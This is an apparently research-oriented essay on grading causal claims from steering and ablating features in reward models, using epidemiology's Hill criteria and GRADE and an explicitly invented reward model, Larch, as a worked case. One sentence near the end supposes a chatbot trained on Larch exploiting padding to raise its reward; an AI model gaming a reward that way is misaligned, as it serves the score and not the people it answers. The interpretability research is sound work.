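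A comparison with the SAE's unedited reconstruction would have made the causal case stronger, because the reconstruction alone shifted rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the layers used. Ablating ten random features with similar activity would also have helped, by showing whether the choice of features matters. The experiment also doesn't support claims about any single feature or about the effect of increasing formatting features.

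### A study that both steers and ablates

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues removed features and repeated the test, though in a trained language model rather than a reward model. They used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at mathematics, rewarding only correct answers inside a tag or box. They trained one SAE on activations from before, during and after reinforcement learning, so they could follow the same features throughout. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup.

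They then added those features' directions to the original model.

| Dose | Correct, in required format | Correct, in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Trained model, no steering | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering at a dose of 10 reproduced the whole measured gain from training, and random directions showed no such peak. Most of that gain came from how answers were presented. The share of answers that were correct in any format rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, which is well within the margin of error.

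Du and colleagues ablated a different set of features, which they associate with arithmetic reasoning. Removing these from the trained model lowered format-independent accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, which is harder. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a chosen level in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added in that comparison. Du and colleagues suggest that the trained model has to keep these features active as it works, and that a fixed vector cannot imitate this.

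The study therefore has strong controls, but it never fully tests one set of features by both removing and adding them while measuring the same outcome. The test of the arithmetic features comes closest, since removing them had a clear effect and adding them had a small one. For formatting, the obvious missing test is to ablate the features the researchers steered and count correct answers in the required format. A measure that ignores format could hardly have detected a loss of formatting. The ablations were also inconclusive in the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models.

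### The coherence check

If a feature's own activation works like the injected one, the steering slope should predict the ablation effect:

predicted fall in reward = β(a − a₀)

Here β is the slope per unit of the feature, a is the feature's natural activation on the text, and a₀ is its value after ablation. If a sweep on 200 answers gives a politeness slope of 0.40 points per standard deviation, and the feature averages 1.5 standard deviations above a₀ on those answers, ablation should lower the average reward by 0.60 points. For two responses at 2.0 and 1.2 standard deviations, it should reduce the first one's reward lead by 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 points.

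| Measured fall | Share of prediction | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 95% | Natural and injected activation have similar effects |
| 0.10 | 17% | Other pathways compensate, or the reward responds only above the natural level |
| 1.10 | 183% | The reward is already levelling off, so adding more does less than removing |

If the slope has a standard error of 0.03 and the ablation effect one of 0.05, the difference between prediction and measurement has a standard error of about 0.07, if the errors are independent. A fall of 0.57 is then consistent with the prediction, and the other two are not. Resampling by prompt avoids the need to assume independence.

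The check can fail simply because it uses averages. Suppose half the answers have an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.1, and the other half have an activation of 0 and a slope of 0.7, with a₀ at zero. The averages are again 1.5 and 0.40, but the real ablation effect is (3 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.15. The researcher should therefore make a prediction for each text and then average the predictions. Gradients provide the slope for each text with little compute, and Guo and colleagues found that they usually predict at least the sign of an ablation effect.

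Passing the check proves less than it seems to, because ablating a feature is the same as steering it by −(a − a₀). At a reward head, where the response is nearly linear, the two results are nearly guaranteed to agree for any direction. The check is informative only when later layers can respond differently to ablation and steering. It also cannot detect an impure vector. If a politeness direction also contains warmth, steering adds both and ablation removes both, so only edited texts can test whether the label is right.

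Neither reward-model study measured the effects of both adding and removing the same feature. Nadaf added concept directions but patched whole modules instead of removing those directions, and Sun and colleagues removed features without adding them.

### Which repeats are independent

As with Hill's studies of disease, a repeat of a steering or ablation experiment is worth more when it shares less with the original.

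**Prompts.** A repeat should at least use new texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that steering effects vary between inputs and wordings and sometimes reverse. New texts can also change which features a search selects. When Sun and colleagues selected features using 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features for Skywork stayed the same, but the gain on the Hard split fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. They also selected features using pairs from RM-Bench itself and got a gain of 13.2 points, but that repeat is not independent because the test also came from RM-Bench.

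Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features between such SAEs by direction, ablated each feature and its match, and compared the changes in the network's output. A match passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of matches passed in three settings, and none did when Li shuffled the matches. Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, since 208 of the 512 closest matches failed in the worst setting. These were image networks, so the rates may differ in reward models, but the test is easy to apply there. A researcher can train a second SAE, ablate the matching feature, and check whether the reward changes by similar amounts on the same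 texts.

The residual stream carries a feature from one layer to the next, so finding similar slopes at layers 16 and 17 is close to making the same measurement twice. Repeating the test at a distant layer, using a direction derived there from different texts, adds more evidence.

The six reward models in the SteerRM table all descend from Llama-3.1-8B, and QRM and URM started from versions of Skywork, so they clearly count for far fewer than six independent models. If k results have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as precise as the mean of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent results. With six models and a guessed correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 independent results. The same caution applies to the arithmetic ablation by Du and colleagues. They repeated it with four training procedures, which usefully tests whether the result depends on the procedure but not whether it depends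 on the starting model.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the test on a reward model based on Gemma 2, using SAEs trained on Gemma. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal accuracy stayed at about 68%. Because this repeat is more independent, it adds more evidence than a test on another Llama model would. But it used the same benchmark and the same method for choosing features, so an error in either could affect both results.

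## Grading a claim from start to finish

After these tests, a researcher may have a steep steering curve, a weak ablation effect and one successful repeat, and must then decide what to claim about the feature. To combine mixed evidence like this, epidemiologists have tried informal judgement, point scores and formal grades.

Hill relied on judgement. He had no doubt that the Welsh nickel refinery was dangerous, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. The extra cancers occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes, and nobody who joined after the refinery made certain changes in 1923 had developed nasal cancer. Hill thought this pattern made up for the evidence he lacked. But two readers who judge this way can reach different conclusions without knowing which piece of evidence they disagree about.

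A point score makes the judgement explicit. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* gives one point for each of Hill's nine considerations and treats a total of 7 to 9 as high confidence. This scoring would be far too generous for steering experiments. Every sweep gets the points for temporality and experiment, and about half of all directions get the point for gradient. A large slope, a plausible explanation, a repeat on new prompts and a similar feature in another model bring the total to 7. A claim could therefore be rated high confidence while failing specificity and coherence, the two considerations that gain the most importance in steering experiments.

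### How GRADE treats a gradient

GRADE rates medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or indirectness, where the evidence answers a slightly different question from the one asked. They can raise the rating for non-randomised studies with large effects, by one level if the relative risk is above 2 and by two if it is above 5.

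A credible dose-response gradient can also add one level at most. Under *GRADE guidance 38* (Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, 2023), reviewers decide whether the gradient is credible before giving it any weight. The paper rejects the original reason for adding a level, which was that a gradient makes confounding less likely. The two most important questions are whether the analysis was sound, which requires at least three doses, and whether confounding could have produced the gradient. Reviewers also consider whether the gradient appears within studies as well as between them, whether studies agree on it, and whether indirect evidence such as a known mechanism supports it.

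Their main example is coffee and pancreatic cancer. In one study, the relative risk was 2.1 for people who drank one or two cups a day, 2.8 for three or four, and 3.2 for five or more. Applying the rules mechanically could raise the evidence from low to high, with one level added for the large effect and another for the gradient. Later prospective studies found no causal relationship. Murad and colleagues attribute the association to smoking, which is more common among coffee drinkers and has its own gradient. But in the figures they cite, even 40 cigarettes a day raised the risk only about 2.1 times, so smoking alone can't have produced a relative risk of 3.2. Chance or another bias must have contributed.

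GRADE's logic applies fairly well to neural networks, though it was not designed for them. A sweep is an experiment, so evidence for an injection claim would start at high. A rising curve would not raise the rating, because the rules for rating up apply to non-randomised studies. For a claim about verbosity in text, the same sweep is indirect evidence, so its rating would drop one or two levels, to moderate or low, until the researcher tests edited texts.

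### Five tiers for claims about networks

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for judging claims about neural network internals, cites both Hill and GRADE. It has five tiers, each adding requirements to the one before.

| Tier | Main evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined feature, a testable prediction and a measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than a random ablation of the same size |
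| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient and specific, and the result repeats |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| 5. Validated within scope | The function of every component is known, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

A claim moves up a tier only when it meets every condition for that tier, so excellent controls cannot compensate for an unreliable measurement. Two other verdicts fall outside the tiers. "Underdetermined" means several explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means the evidence contradicts the claim.

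Under these rules, a steering curve alone leaves a claim at the lowest tier, however steep the curve, because the second tier requires ablation. This precaution is sensible when most directions can move the reward, but it is too strict for components whose backups can take over after ablation, such as the three GPT-2 heads that help choose "Mary".

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places SAE features in general between the first and second tiers. It notes that demonstrations often set a feature to 5 or 10 times its typical activation and that researchers rarely measure what else changes at each dose.

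Unlike a score, tiers show which kind of evidence is missing. A score of 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence supports, and it could describe a claim with strong controls and no ablation or one with a strong ablation and no controls. However, a tier's requirements are also a checklist, and unlike Hill's considerations, they are compulsory. Some of the framework's cut-offs are also arbitrary. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* suggests a selectivity index above 10 as one way to show specificity, and Barez and colleagues admit that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis.

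Automating the list could make grading worse. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and checks whether it contains evidence for each guideline. This can catch a missing control but is less likely to catch one that was too easy to beat, such as random directions in a reward model. A tier is most useful as a short label on a written argument that lists the remaining rival explanations.

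### Stating the assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that such arguments usually leave out their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For example, steering an SAE feature can show that its direction affects the output, but crediting the effect to that feature assumes that the SAE has found the network's real units. They cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

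Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as an ablation effect, as causal support without stating the assumptions this required. Three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of methods, distinguished the measure of success from support for a causal claim.

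A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and could hardly have found a section in the main text. They agreed in only 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed assumptions. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a measure of success for assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. The first audit is better evidence, though one person coded its ten hand-picked papers.

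The proposed remedy doesn't depend on how common the problem is. Authors would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would then list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu recognise that these statements could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could actually fail.

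### An invented case: verbosity in Larch

The reward model Larch and all its results below are invented. Larch's average reward margin is 4 points. A team wants to claim that Larch rewards verbosity. They have computed a verbosity direction at a middle layer from wordy and plain answers.

That claim could mean that Larch likes wordy phrasing or just that it likes long answers. The difference matters in real models too. *CoLD* (2025), which studies models that score steps in mathematical reasoning, attributes their length bias partly to the number of tokens and partly to stylistic habits such as redundant phrasing. The team therefore considers three explanations for whatever the sweep finds and gives each a starting probability:

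- The direction has no special connection with reward (60%).
- It affects reward mainly because it carries length (20%).
- It affects reward mainly through wordy phrasing (20%).

These figures and some of the likelihoods that follow are judgements. They are meant to show how much each result should change a reasonable person's confidence in the claim.

The team also fixes the layer, doses, controls and outcomes in advance. Stating the claim prevents a search for settings that favor it, though it does not change any of the probabilities. The number of combinations to search can grow quickly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considered seven neuron counts for each of five biases, which makes 16,807 combinations.

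The team steers 400 answers, half over 300 tokens and half under 100. As negative controls, it also measures how much higher correct answers score than incorrect ones, and grammatical answers than ungrammatical ones, using pairs of equal length. The team tolerates a drop of up to 0.2 points in each of these gaps.

| Dose, in natural standard deviations | Change in reward | Loss of accuracy lead | Loss of grammar lead |
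|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The reward rises at every dose. For comparison, the team computed 200 control directions from irrelevant contrasts, such as gardening versus cooking, and matched them by how far they move the final activation. 96 of the controls (48%) also produce a steady rise. A steady rise is therefore at most about 2.1 times (1/0.48) as likely if the direction has a special connection with reward as if it does not.

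The slope is more informative. At a dose of 1, the verbosity direction adds 0.60 points. The control slopes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.30, and only 5 of the 200 reach 0.60. The team had predicted a slope of 0.5, give or take 0.3, if either length or phrasing was responsible. Assuming normal distributions, the observed slope is about 7 times as likely if one of those explanations is true as it is if there is no special connection. The probability of no special connection should therefore fall from 60% to 18%, while the probabilities of length and phrasing each rise to 41%. The factor of 7 replaces the 2.1 rather than multiplying it, because both come from the same curve.

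The curve nearly levels off above 1.5 standard deviations. It keeps this shape when the team holds the final rescaling at its unsteered value, so normalisation is not the cause. But Larch might stop rewarding either length or phrasing beyond some level, so the plateau does not change the probabilities.

The negative controls give another reason to set the plateau aside. Each loss has a standard error of 0.03. At a dose of 1.5, both 95% intervals lie within the tolerance, but at a dose of 2 the interval for the accuracy lead runs from 0.13 to 0.25. Steering may be damaging Larch's judgement there, so the team limits its claim to doses of up to 1.5. Passing at lower doses is modest evidence, because 120 of the 200 control directions also pass both tests at a dose of 1. If a real effect would pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The probability of no special connection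 falls to about 13%, and the probabilities of the other two explanations rise to 44% each.

Next, the team separates verbosity from length. It computes a length direction from plain answers to questions that need longer or shorter replies. This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the verbosity direction, and its own slope, for a vector of the same size, is 0.80. After the team subtracts length from the verbosity direction and restores its size, the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.15. The numbers fit the formula for a mixed vector:

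0.60 = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.80

Length accounts for 0.48 of the 0.60 points. The remaining slope of 0.15 is unremarkable, since 62 of the 200 controls have slopes at least as large. Subtracting length from the verbosity direction assigns all the overlap to length, so the team also subtracts verbosity from the length direction, and length keeps a slope of 0.55. Length therefore predicts most of the verbosity effect, but not the other way around.

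This step should change the team's confidence the most. The team estimates that a remainder this small would appear 70% of the time if length were responsible, 10% if phrasing were, and 30% if the direction had no special connection with reward. The length explanation rises to 79% probability, and the phrasing explanation falls to 11%. An unknown third feature could still be involved, so the report should also include the sensitivity bound.

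The last test is ablation on 200 matched pairs of answers. Each pair has a wordy version and a plain version that give the same facts. The wordy versions are longer and score 0.5 standard deviations higher on the feature.

| Pairs | Steering slope | Predicted fall in the wordy version's lead | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.48 (0.38 to 0.58) |
| Short answers | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) |

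Both results pass the coherence check. On long answers, ablating the feature lowers the wordy version's lead by 0.48 points, from 1.10 to 0.62. Ablating only what remains of the feature after subtracting length lowers the lead by just 0.08.

None of the control ablations lowers the lead by more than 0.30, but they are a weak comparison because wordy and plain versions hardly differ along a gardening direction. Ablation is also effectively steering in reverse, so it partly repeats the sweep. The team counts the result as a factor of only 2 against the explanation that there is no special connection, which leaves that explanation at 5%, length at 83% and phrasing at 12%. Ablation is more useful for wording the claim, because it shows that the feature's own activation matters, mainly on long answers.

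The team writes its verdict in the form that Mechanistic Validity recommends:

| Part of the verdict | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tier | Causally suggestive |
| Claim | The verbosity feature contributes to Larch's reward on long answers, mostly through length |
| Strongest evidence | Ablation removes 0.48 of a 1.10-point lead |
| Weakest evidence | One model and one way of computing the direction |
| Next test | Repeat with a direction from an SAE, then in an unrelated reward model |
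| Scope | Answers over 300 tokens; steering doses of up to 1.5 standard deviations |

Padding can still do harm, because rewriting a long answer to be wordier raises its reward by 1.10 points, and a chatbot trained on Larch could exploit that. The verdict is about how padding raises reward, and it suggests that developers should correct for length before they try to change how Larch scores phrasing.

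The verdict also should not extend to other models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct answer to school mathematics problems 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. After the researchers nulled length, the rates were 46.6% and 45.8%, roughly as expected if length had caused the gap. A Skywork model based on Llama did better when the correct answer was concise (75.2% versus 67.7%). This agrees with Nadaf's three pairs, in which Skywork preferred the shorter versions.

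A different result in the length test would have supported a stronger claim. If the slope had fallen only from 0.60 to 0.50, about 10 of the 200 controls would have matched it. The likelihoods for length and phrasing would have been swapped, raising the probability of phrasing to 79%, and the team could have claimed that Larch probably rewards wordy phrasing itself. The tier would still have stayed the same until the team showed sufficiency and repeated the result.

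A failed ablation would have overturned the verdict. Suppose it had lowered the lead on long answers by only 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.13. The feature's activation would contribute little or nothing on those answers. The team could still say that adding the vector raises Larch's reward, but it would have to drop the claim that the feature contributes to the scores of ordinary answers.

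### A table for reviewers

| Curve pattern | Innocent explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Most directions do this; the vector contains a correlated feature | Compare slopes with irrelevant contrasts; subtract the correlated feature and steer again |
| Reward rises but the margin stays flat | Steering adds the same amount to every response | Compare the feature's natural level in the two responses and ablate it |
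| Flat start, then a rise | The outcome is a yes-or-no choice; steering activates a unit that ordinary text never does | Plot the margin; list the units active only under steering |
| Plateau | Rescaling; a redundant feature; a bounded outcome | Hold the rescaling fixed; suppress the other feature; use an unbounded outcome |
| Rise, then a fall | Rescaling on high-scoring texts; damage to the model | Split the texts by starting reward; check margins on unrelated pairs |
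| Same change for +v and −v | General disturbance | Compare with control directions that disturb the model equally |
| Exactly zero effect | Wrong sign with clipping; a bug | Reverse the sign; steer one response along the reward direction |
| Large effect of adding, small effect of removing | Backups; a feature that is inactive on these texts | Ablate the backups too; use texts where the feature is active |
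| Smooth average curve | Sharp thresholds at different doses | Plot individual prompts |
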